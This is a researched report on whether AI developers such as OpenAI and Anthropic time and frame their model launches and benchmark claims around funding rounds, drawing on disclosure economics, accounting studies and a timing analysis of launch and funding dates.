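# How fundraising shapes when AI developers announce capability results and how they present them

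## How AI developers raise money and announce results

Companies that build the largest AI models spend more on computing power than their sales yet cover, and they raise much of the difference by selling shares. They also test their models and publish the results, and investors, customers, rivals, regulators and job seekers read them. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both sold shares in the autumn of 2026. A capability claim is any public statement by a developer about what its model can do, with or without a test score.

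### Private rounds, employee sales and public offerings

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. It raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares, or notes that later convert to shares, and sells them to chosen investors at an agreed valuation. The company and the investors first negotiate the price and the amount. Once they agree on the main terms, the investors carry out due diligence (checks on the company's claims) and lawyers draw up the contracts. Signing commits the investors to pay. They pay at a closing, and a large round often has several closings because some investors are ready sooner than others. The company can announce the round at any of these points, and the press often reports it before the company does.

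OpenAI's autumn round went through most of these stages publicly over about two months, so there are several possible dates for when it raised the money. In mid-September investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought itself worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By late October the target was $1.25 trillion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates in the lead. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cited sources who called the deal an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. OpenAI had at first wanted at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but cut the plan back after a sell-off in AI shares, according to *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. About $11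 billion had reached OpenAI's account by Friday 6 November, in a first closing, and Bloomberg's sources expected the rest within weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion.

Valuations in these announcements are usually "post-money", meaning they include the new cash. New investors' share of the company is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at $965 billion post-money. The new investors were therefore getting 65/965 of the company, or 6.7%, and the business was valued at $900 billion without the new cash. Quartz (2026) noted that the company's valuation had been $380 billion three months earlier. If Anthropic had raised the same $65 billion on top of that earlier valuation, it would have given up 65/445, or 14.6%. The $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, so the new commitments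 came to $50 billion.

In an employee share sale, staff sell shares they already own, usually to outside investors at a price the company has arranged. The staff keep the proceeds, so the company raises no cash, but the sale helps it keep people whose pay is mostly in shares, and the price gives the public an updated valuation. Existing holders can also sell shares as part of a larger transaction. In Anthropic's stock market listing, existing stockholders sold 23.6 million shares at $83 each, for almost $2 billion, none of which went to the company.

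That listing was an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Unlike a private round, an IPO requires the company to publish a prospectus, the S-1, which it files with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company is legally liable for errors in the prospectus. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). The filing became public on 26 October (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*, 2026), and a version with third-quarter results followed on 2 November (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic first told investors to expect a price between $70 and $78 a share. It settled on $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million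 to 980 million (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). On the day it set the price, Anthropic also gave the banks running the sale an option on a further 147 million shares, which they used in full (Anthropic, 2026).

The offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion before fees, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a concurrent private sale. All seven make chips or memory or rent out computing power, so some of their investment can come back to them as payment.

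After an IPO, the market reprices a company's shares every trading day. Anthropic's shares traded above $110 on 1 December, up from roughly $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Such a rise brings the company no cash by itself, but it raises the value of staff shares and lets the company raise the same amount later by selling fewer new shares, which dilutes existing owners less.

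### Why developers return to investors so often

Anthropic sold shares in February, May and November 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. By September it was in talks to raise more, and it plans to list its shares in 2027.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts help to explain the pace. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, compared the third-quarter 2026 figures in Anthropic's filing with press reports of what OpenAI had told its investors. Wheatley's *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) give the 2025 results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding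 at $1.25T valuation* (2026) report how much each company has promised to spend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.07 billion | Wheatley; TechSpot |
| Loss, 2025 | more than $8 billion (operating) | $21 billion | Wheatley; TechSpot |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion | Dina |
| Operating loss, third quarter 2026 | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | Dina |
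| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion (November) | more than $665 billion (July; chips and data centres) | EconoTimes; Deutscher |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's "adjusted" loss also leaves out the shares it gives staff as pay. Those shares cost $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report. Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

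Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it owes noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

OpenAI's operating losses partly explain its return to investors. The $11 billion from the first closing in November roughly equals one quarter's adjusted operating loss, although operating losses and cash spending are different measures, so this does not mean that the money lasted three months. Revenue growth has not offset these losses. EconoTimes reported that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months before.

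Losses explain much less of Anthropic's need for capital. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion of it, and that its operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Anthropic needs capital for future payments under its contracts for computing power. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing on top of the $895.4 billion in the table. The remaining $131 billion and the roughly $118 billion from the November share sales together cover less than a quarter of the total. The payments fall due over years, and revenue should cover a large part of them. If revenue grows more slowly than planned, the company will have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate.

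A developer has to reserve chips and data centres well before it knows how good its next model will be or how many people will pay for it. Investors who finance this are betting on future models, and the published results of current models are among the few pieces of evidence they have.

### Benchmarks and self-reported scores

Most of those results are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows different models to be tested in the same way. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real faults from open-source Python programs. For each fault, the model receives the program's code and a user's description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The benchmark's software then runs tests that the model has not seen. The repair counts only if the tests for that fault now pass and the parts of the program that worked before still work.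 The score is the percentage of faults the model repairs.

Such a number is less exact than it looks. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample of all repairs of this kind, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)). Two models that score 80% and 82% may therefore be equally good at these repairs.

A self-reported score is one that a developer measures on its own model and publishes itself. This is not improper, and before a launch it is often the only option because nobody else has the model. But the developer's staff choose the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and prompts during the test) and the reasoning effort (how much computation the model may use before it answers). They also see the result before deciding whether to publish it. To repeat the measurement, an outsider needs access to the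 same model and a full description of those settings.

### Where results reach the public

Developers announce results mainly through launch posts, which are blog posts or press releases that introduce a model, usually with a table comparing its headline scores with those of rivals. The developer writes the post, and no outside body has to approve the scores. Independent testers can start checking them once the model is on sale, and their results may take hours or weeks to appear. If the developer announces a result from an unreleased model, outside testers cannot run the test unless the developer gives them access.

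Many developers publish a system card on the day they announce a model. This is a longer technical document, sometimes several hundred pages, that describes the model's tests and risks. It can include findings by outside evaluators who had access before the launch, so it is the channel most likely to include an independent check made before publication. However, these evaluators often test for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and don't check the headline scores. The developer also decides what access they get and edits the document.

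Leaderboards rank models from many developers. Some operators run every model themselves under the same settings, some collect scores that developers send in, and some show visitors two anonymous answers and ask which is better. A leaderboard offers an independent check on a developer's figures only if its operator does the measuring. That check normally comes after launch, though developers sometimes give an operator early access.

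Companies may brief journalists under embargo, sharing material about a model before the public hears of it on the condition that the journalists publish nothing until a set time. This gives journalists time to write and call experts, but seldom enough to repeat a large set of tests, so first-day stories tend to report the company's own figures. Staff posts on social media are the least formal channel. Employees hint at coming models, share striking examples and argue with critics, sometimes days before there is any document to check their posts against. Other researchers reply quickly, and their replies are the only outside review these posts get.

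AI developers also make capability claims when they announce funding. Anthropic's statement on its May round gave the company's revenue rate, above $47 billion a year, and quoted an investor in the round who called current technological progress "breathtaking". The statement contained no benchmark scores.

### Motive, misleading presentation and cause

On Thursday 5 November 2026, the day before the $11 billion reached its account, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. Deutscher's article on both events reported that OpenAI's engineers had used the model to write 948 exploits (working attacks) against the Linux operating system and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Concluding that OpenAI inflated these numbers to please investors would require separate evidence for each of three claims.

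OpenAI stood to gain from good news because it was selling shares that week and had more to sell. Nearly every developer has a similar motive at nearly every launch, so the motive alone proves little.

Whether the presentation was misleading depends on the model and on how the engineers counted exploits. A researcher could settle the question without knowing about the funding round, by checking what qualified as an exploit, how many attempts failed, how much of the work people did, and whether Mozilla confirmed the flaws in Firefox.

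The hardest claim to establish is that fundraising caused OpenAI to publish what it did when it did, because this requires a comparison with what OpenAI would have done had it not needed the money. Developers also compete for customers and staff, so they always have a reason to publish impressive numbers. Two events a day apart are not enough to rule out coincidence, but internal messages could show a link, as could a launch date that was moved to suit investors or a regular difference between launches close to funding rounds and launches far from them.

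## Why raising money rewards strong claims

A company selling shares gains if investors think well of it on the day they agree on a price. In September 2026, investors were offering OpenAI a post-money valuation of $1.2 trillion. An investment of $20 billion would have bought 1.67% of the company at that valuation, but 1.33% at the $1.5 trillion OpenAI thought it was worth. Existing shareholders would have kept the difference, which is worth $4 billion even at the lower valuation. Investors who changed their minds a month later could not get their money back without showing some kind of wrongdoing.

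A capability claim can be worth billions of dollars if it raises the price investors pay for a developer's shares, which depends on whether they believe it. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled markets in which sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. These models help explain which claims are credible and when a seller gains by leaving out results.

### Signals and boasts

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how workers can convince employers of a talent that employers cannot see. As Milgrom (1981) summarizes the argument in *Good News and Bad News*, talented workers buy more education than others to signal their talent. This works only if the signal costs untalented workers more. Suppose employers pay graduates $100,000 more over a career, and a degree costs a talented student $60,000 in fees and effort but a weaker student $150,000, because the weaker student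 needs more years and tutoring. The talented student gains $40,000 by enrolling, while the weaker one would lose $50,000. Employers can then treat the degree as proof of talent even if the student learned nothing useful.

Letting outsiders test a model before launch is a signal of this kind. It does the developer little harm if the model is good and a great deal if it is bad. Praising a model in a launch post is equally easy for every developer, so investors learn nothing from praise alone. A self-reported score falls between the two. It separates good models from bad ones as long as a high score is harder to get with a bad model, but not if any developer can easily get one by training on similar questions.

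*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) draws a related distinction between claims that a buyer can check after the sale and claims that nobody can check. A diamond seller can state the weight of a stone and promise to take it back if it weighs less. A doctor who tells patients "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" takes no such risk, because nobody can settle what "best" means. A SWE-bench Verified score published with the harness and reasoning effort can be checked in much the same way as the diamond's weight, whereas a statement that a model thinks like an expert is nearly as hard to check as the doctor's claim.

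### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman showed that a seller who cannot lie gains nothing by keeping quiet about unflattering facts that can be checked. Suppose a seller offers a closed box that could hold 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even with no competitors.

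The same reasoning applies to companies and test results. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every company has a test result that shows its quality exactly. If investors valued a silent company at the average, 0.5, every company above 0.5 would publish. The companies still silent would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and the average of the rest would halve again. This continues until only a company with a quality of zero has no reason to publish.

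Milgrom independently reached the same conclusion and showed that it holds only if the buyer can detect that the seller is withholding information. Buyers of apples can do this because they know the seller has counted the apples. Readers of a launch post usually can't tell whether results are missing, because they don't know which benchmarks the developer ran.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of a salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman then shows the k best. This version fits launch posts well, because they have limited room and their readers have limited patience. Suppose a developer has 20 unrelated results, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and prints the top five. Those five will average about 0.86, although all 20 average 0.5. Readers who know there were 20 can correct for this, since none of the other 15 can be higher than the lowest printed score. But readers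 who think there were only five will greatly overestimate the model, even though every printed score is true.

### When investors cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Dye's answer was that investors may not know whether the managers have the information. A silent company may be hiding a bad result or may have no result, and a company with no result cannot prove that it has none.

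A numerical version shows how much a company can hide. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but now a company has a result only with probability p. It publishes any result above some threshold t and hides any result below it. Two groups of companies are therefore silent. Those without a result make up 1 − p of all companies and have an average quality of 1/2. Those hiding a result make up p·t of all companies and have an average quality of t/2. Investors know this and value a silent company at the average of the two groups:

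[(1 − p)·1/2 + p·t·t/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

At the threshold, a company must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this value must equal t. Multiplying out gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If p is 0.8, the square root of 0.2 is 0.447, and t is 0.447/1.447, or 0.31.

| Chance that a company has a result (p) | Threshold below which it hides the result (t) | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result | Average published result |
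|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% | 78% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | none silent | 0.50 |

Even when investors are 95% sure that a result exists, companies hide the worst 18% of results. Investors value silent companies correctly on average, but they cannot tell which ones are hiding a bad result and which have no result. When investors are 80% sure that a result exists, a company hiding a result of 0.05 is valued at 0.31. A company that never ran the test is also valued at 0.31, although the average quality of untested companies is 0.5, so the weak company gains at the untested company's expense.

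Investors may also be less careful than the model assumes. If they infer nothing from silence and value every silent company at 0.5, companies will hide every result below 0.5, and the hidden results will average 0.25. Investors will then pay twice what those companies are worth.

For AI developers, p is the probability readers assign to a developer having run a given benchmark. It is close to 1 if the developer reported that benchmark for its previous AI model, or if all its rivals report it. Readers would notice a missing score, so the developer should publish even a mediocre one. For a new, obscure or expensive benchmark, p is much lower, and the developer can leave out a poor score without raising much suspicion. The model therefore predicts that unpublished results will be worse on average than published ones, and that most of them will be on benchmarks readers did not expect to see.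 It also predicts that developers will avoid publishing full lists of the tests they run, because such a list would push p towards 1.

None of this requires reporting false numbers or is unique to AI companies. A developer that sells no shares can still hide poor scores from its customers. Fundraising adds a date when investors' opinion of the developer affects how much money it can raise.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

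Threshold models such as Dye's imply that companies with good news disclose more. *An Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory* (Lang and Lundholm, 1992) measured disclosure by financial analysts' ratings of companies' annual reports, other publications and investor relations. It found that better-performing companies disclosed more, as these models predict, but that may be because successful companies have more to talk about.

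Lang and Lundholm later studied share sales directly. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000) compared 41 small industrial firms that were already on the stock market and sold new shares in 1992 with similar firms that did not. Starting six months before the offering, the firms selling shares published much more, especially in the categories where managers had the most discretion. Neither current nor future earnings explained the increase, which tended to be largest where existing shareholders were selling their own shares in the same offering.

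Lang and Lundholm used share prices to test whether the extra disclosure had informed investors or hyped the stock. Issuers that had kept their disclosure steady saw their share prices rise before the offering and fall only slightly when they announced it. Prices also rose beforehand for issuers that had sharply increased their disclosure, but they fell much further on the announcement and kept falling relative to the comparison firms. If the extra news had been sound, the earlier gains should have lasted. Lang and Lundholm concluded that the extra disclosure may have been hype, and that it may have worked, because the later losses suggest that buyers in the offering overpaid.

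Forty-one firms is a small sample, but a much larger study found a similar split. Jo and Kim (2007), in *Disclosure frequency and earnings management*, counted about 103,000 press releases around 1,431 seasoned offerings from 1990 to 1997. Companies that published often before and after the offering had more reliable earnings figures and better returns afterwards. Companies that published much more before the offering and then went quiet had less reliable earnings figures and worse returns. Jo and Kim did not assess the content of the press releases, so they could not show that any one of them was misleading.

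A change in US rules gave researchers a better test of cause and effect. Until 2005 the rules discouraged companies from seeking publicity before a public offering. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013) compared issuers before and after the Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed those rules. After the change, issuers published about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in the 90 days before filing for an offering, and a larger share of the news was good. Good news before the offering was not associated with poor returns afterward, though Shroff and colleagues warn that the small sample made this test weak. Share prices usually fall 2% to 3% when a company announces an offering, and this fall was about 0.7 percentage points smaller after the reform, which suggests that investors were better informed. The researchers also point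 to evidence that hype before offerings disappeared after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened financial reporting. If that is right, the amount of hype depends on how well outsiders can check a company's other information.

#### Earnings before and after an IPO

Companies also have some freedom over the numbers they report. A company that ships goods in December and gets paid in March counts the sale in December. Accountants call such adjustments accruals, and managers use judgement in making them, such as when they estimate how many customers will never pay. Generous accruals raise reported profit this year and often lower it in later years.

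Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, examined 1,649 US companies that went public between 1980 and 1992. They estimated the accruals that each company's sales growth would normally produce in its industry, and treated the rest as the managers' choice. They then sorted the companies into quarters by the size of that remainder, from most cautious to most aggressive. Over about three years, starting a few months after the companies' first annual accounts as public companies, shares in the most cautious quarter returned 39% on average, and shares in the most aggressive quarter returned 14%. After adjusting for the market, the gap in cumulative returns was about 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method.

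These results are consistent with managers inflating profits to exploit trusting investors, but Teoh and colleagues note that they do not prove intent. Armstrong (2016), in *Abnormal Accruals in Newly Public Companies*, offers the innocent explanation that newly listed companies spend much of the money they have just raised on inventory and customer credit, which raises accruals without any manipulation. Armstrong found no link between unusual accruals and the issue price, the later share price or insiders' trading profits. If an AI developer published impressive results just before a funding round, the cause would be open to the same dispute.

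Investors may also recognize the inflation and discount for it. *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?* (Shivakumar, 2000) found that companies did inflate earnings around share sales, but that investors inferred this and marked the shares down when the sale was announced. This discounting protects investors, but it leaves developers with a reason to exaggerate. If investors assume that every developer's score is five points too high, they will read an honest 80 as 75, and the developer has to report 85 to get credit for 80. Every developer then exaggerates, and none gains an advantage.

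#### How far the evidence carries over

Of the findings on seasoned offerings, those about managers apply best to AI developers. The studies show that managers who want a good price tend to publish more before a sale, particularly where they have the most freedom over what they publish. AI developers have at least as much freedom over benchmark tables, which no auditor has to approve. The publicity restrictions that Shroff and colleagues studied apply to public offerings, not to private rounds.

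The share-price evidence applies less well to AI developers. Private companies have no daily share price, so researchers cannot look for a fall after the announcement. Buyers in a private round are mostly professional investors who can ask for unpublished results, though they may not run their own tests. Anthropic has had a public share price only since November 2026, so nobody can repeat Teoh and colleagues' three-year comparison on its shares before late 2029.

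The leading developers also sell shares so often that few months are far enough from a sale to serve as a comparison. Every month from August 2025 to November 2026 fell within the six months before one of Anthropic's three share sales in 2026. For such a company, a burst of announcements in the six months before a share sale is very little evidence that the two are linked, so tests of whether launches cluster around share sales need much shorter windows.

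### What exaggeration costs

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, and that buyers would not talk to later customers, because a seller in that position has the most reason to mislead. AI developers, by contrast, return to investors every few months and often approach the same ones. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to avoid losing the profits they expect from future sales. A developer that expects to raise much more money later has a similar reason to be accurate now.

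A hypothetical company sells $20 billion of shares this year and plans to sell $60 billion next year. An exaggerated claim would raise this year's share price by 5%, saving existing shareholders about $1 billion. If outsiders expose the claim before next year's sale, that sale's price will be 5% lower, costing existing shareholders about $3 billion. In purely financial terms, the exaggeration is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure before the second sale is below about 30%. It becomes less profitable if the later sale is larger or exposure comes sooner.

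Once a model is released, independent testers, or customers who try it on their own work, can expose an overstated claim within days. A developer that overstates a headline score by ten points can expect this to become public before a large funding round has fully closed. Smaller overstatements are safer for the developer, because a gap of two or three points may come from the test harness, the reasoning effort or chance, and the developer can cite any of these.

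Releasing a model also does not let outsiders check every claim about it. A customer with access to GPT-6 Cyber can see how well it writes exploits, but cannot work out how OpenAI's engineers arrived at their count of 948.

Most outside tests of a model have to wait until it is released. By then the developer may have changed it, which could innocently explain any difference between the announced score and a later one. Demonstrations are even harder to check, because the developer picks the task and may have recorded several attempts. Even if a demonstration is accurate, viewers do not learn how often the model fails. Forecasts are the least likely to be proved wrong before the money arrives. If a chief executive predicts that a model will do a certain kind of work within two years, nobody can show that the prediction is wrong until then, and a developer that raises money every six months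 will have closed several rounds in the meantime. Missed forecasts still hurt credibility, but investors find it hard to tell an insincere forecast from an honest mistake.

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark and expose an inflated score, so any exaggeration is more likely to appear in demonstrations, predictions and claims about unreleased models. A developer with accurate benchmark tables may still be making inflated claims elsewhere.

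Existing investors may also be slow to punish exaggeration. Their shares gain value on paper when new investors pay more, so they may not want to expose a claim that attracts those investors. A company also has less incentive to protect its reputation before a share sale that it expects to be its last large one. Some incentive remains, because staff and founders usually still hold shares that they want to sell at a good price later.

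### Customers, recruits and prestige

Developers would have reasons to publish strong results even if they never sold another share. Business customers compare benchmark tables when they choose a model, and a higher ranking can bring in revenue within weeks. Researchers prefer to work where the best models are. Scientists and executives also want credit for being first. Dye's threshold applies equally to all of these audiences, so a missing benchmark score is not by itself evidence about fundraising.

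Customers pay mainly for what a model can do now, and they can try it before spending much money, whereas investors pay for years of future profits, most of which depend on models that do not yet exist. Results from unreleased models and forecasts of rapid progress are therefore more useful for raising money than for selling subscriptions. They also appeal to recruits, because much of a recruit's pay comes in shares whose value depends on future models. A developer that makes these claims may therefore be addressing recruits as well as investors.

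Lang and Lundholm found that disclosure tended to rise most when a company's existing owners were about to sell shares, which customers gain nothing from knowing. This suggests a way to separate the motive of attracting investors from that of attracting customers. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is an employee share sale. If developers made bolder claims before those sales than at other times, competition for customers would be a poor explanation.

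## Whether launches cluster around funding rounds

If developers time launches to suit investors, launches should be more common shortly before funding events than at other times. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber one day before it received $11 billion in November 2026, and other launches have come just as close to funding news. However, the leading developers launch models and raise money so often that many launches would fall close to funding events even if nobody planned it.

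### Launches and funding events since late 2024

The table below covers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models. For each funding event, it lists the latest flagship the company had launched by then. A flagship here means a general-purpose model at or near the top of what the developer sells to everyone. This excludes both specialized models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations in April 2026.

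Anthropic itself is the source for the dates of its $13 billion round (Anthropic, 2025), its $30 billion round (Anthropic, 2026) and the public filing of its prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). Other funding dates come from press reports: Shacknews' *OpenAI secures $6.6 billion in funding, now valued at $157 billion* (2024), SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Launch dates for Claude models since August 2025 are in Anthropic's *Release notes* and, for the latest model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

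| Funding event | Date | Latest flagship by then | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $6.6 billion | 2 October 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 20 |
| xAI, $6 billion | 23 December 2024 | Grok-2, 13 August 2024 | 132 |
| Anthropic, $1 billion from Google | January 2025 | upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | more than 70 |
| Anthropic, $3.5 billion | 3 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 7 |
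| Anthropic, $13 billion | 2 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 28 |
| xAI, $20 billion | 6 January 2026 | Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | 50 |
| Anthropic, $30 billion | 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 7 |
| OpenAI, $122 billion | March 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | at most 26 |
| Anthropic, $65 billion | 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic, public IPO filing | 26 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | 34 |
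| Anthropic, IPO pricing | 18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 9 |
| OpenAI, up to $20 billion | talks reported by 16 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 13 |

In eight of the twelve rows, the launch came no more than 30 days before the funding event. xAI's two rounds are the clearest exceptions. Grok 3 appeared eight weeks after the first, so investors paid while the model was still in training. xAI has no later rows because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but those investors were also buying a rocket and satellite internet business, not just Grok.

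Smaller developers can raise money without a launch. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reached a reported valuation of about $12 billion before it had a product. It previewed its own models, designed for live conversation, on 11 May 2026, according to the software vendor Sneos (2026).

Pritchard (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that OpenAI's latest round was still open on 2 December, at least 77 days after the press began reporting talks. Over the past year, Anthropic has launched a flagship model about every seven weeks. A company launching at that pace would almost certainly have a launch during a round as long as OpenAI's.

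### How many close pairs chance would produce

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. That is an average of 12.6 per developer, or 1.04 every 30 days (12.6 × 30/365). If a developer released models at that rate but at random times, without regard to its investors, it would still have a 65% chance (1 − e^(−1.04)) of at least one launch in the 30 days before any given funding round.

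This average is probably too high for the companies in the table. Only 35 of the 139 releases were closed models, which their developers do not let others download, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell closed models. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had released all 35, they would have averaged 8.75 each. Counting only flagships lowers the figure further, because Baack and colleagues counted versions such as "Pro" and "Flash" separately if the developer made separate claims about them.

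| Launches per year | What the rate describes | Chance of a launch in the 30 days before a round | Chance of a launch within 30 days before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 | Average of 11 developers in 2025 | 65% | 87% |
| 8.75 | Closed models in 2025, if four developers made them all | 51% | 76% |
| 7.7 | Claude Opus and Fable models, August 2025 to November 2026 | 47% | 72% |
| 4 | One flagship per quarter | 28% | 48% |

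The last column matters because people who notice a launch close to a funding round have rarely decided beforehand whether the launch has to come first. They can also choose among several funding dates, such as the first report of talks, the announcement and the final closing. If a round has three such dates, far enough apart to count as independent, a developer that launches as often as Anthropic has an 85% chance (1 − 0.53³) of launching in the 30 days before at least one of them.

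Anthropic's launches were more evenly spaced than random ones, so the 30-day windows after them covered more of the calendar than the 47% in the table suggests. From the Opus 4.1 launch on 5 August 2025 to the IPO pricing on 18 November 2026, 260 of the 471 days (55%) were launch days or fell within 30 days after one. Four of Anthropic's five funding events in this period fell on such days. If five dates were picked at random, at least four would fall on such days 26% of the time.

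### Comparing real dates with shifted ones

Counting launches within 30 days treats a gap of 28 days the same as a gap of zero. A fairer test would use the length of each gap. A researcher would first write down which launches and funding dates count, then average the number of days from each funding date back to the latest launch. The researcher would then move all the funding dates forward by the same random number of days, keeping their spacing, and move any that pass the end of the period around to its start before taking the average again. Repeating this many times would show how often dates unrelated to the launches produce an average gap as short as the real one.

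The results below come from a small count made for this report. It covers only Anthropic, whose release notes list nearly all its launches, and uses all 471 possible shifts, including zero.

| Launches and funding events counted | Average gap before funding events | Average gap on all days | Shifts with a gap at least as short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Opus and Fable launches, 5 events | 15.6 days | 32.2 days | 17 of 471 (3.6%) |
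| Same launches, IPO counted only at its public filing | 17.3 days | 32.2 days | 33 of 471 (7.0%) |
| Same launches, IPO counted only at its pricing | 11.0 days | 32.2 days | 7 of 471 (1.5%) |
| All 16 Claude launches, including Sonnet and Haiku, 5 events | 12.6 days | 20.6 days | 27 of 471 (5.7%) |

Anthropic's funding events came about half as long after a flagship launch as an average day did, and such short gaps would seldom occur by chance. This is weak evidence of a link, because there are only five events, and two of them belong to the same IPO. The dates were also known before the method was chosen, and the choice of method matters a lot, since the cruder 30-day count gave 26%.

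Anthropic's launches and funding events both became more frequent in mid-2026, which would shorten the gaps between them even if they were unrelated. Shifting the funding dates by at most 45 days in either direction largely removes this problem, because each date stays in roughly the same period. Of those 91 shifts, 4 (about 4%) produce an average gap at least as short as the real one, so the trend does not explain the result.

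A company that launches models to impress investors should do so before funding events and not after them. After the first four of the five events, Anthropic's next flagship came 83, 63, 12 and 14 days later, an average of 43 days. The average gap before the same four events was 17 days. (The fifth event, the IPO pricing, is too recent to include.)

The test cannot show whether the launch or the funding announcement moved. Anthropic may have brought a launch forward for investors, or it may have delayed announcing a finished round until a new model was in the news. Some of its funding announcements fit the second explanation. In the post on its $30 billion round, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "launched last week" and as the leading model on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work. In March 2025, it also said that its funding news followed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the post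 on its $65 billion round did not mention Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched that day.

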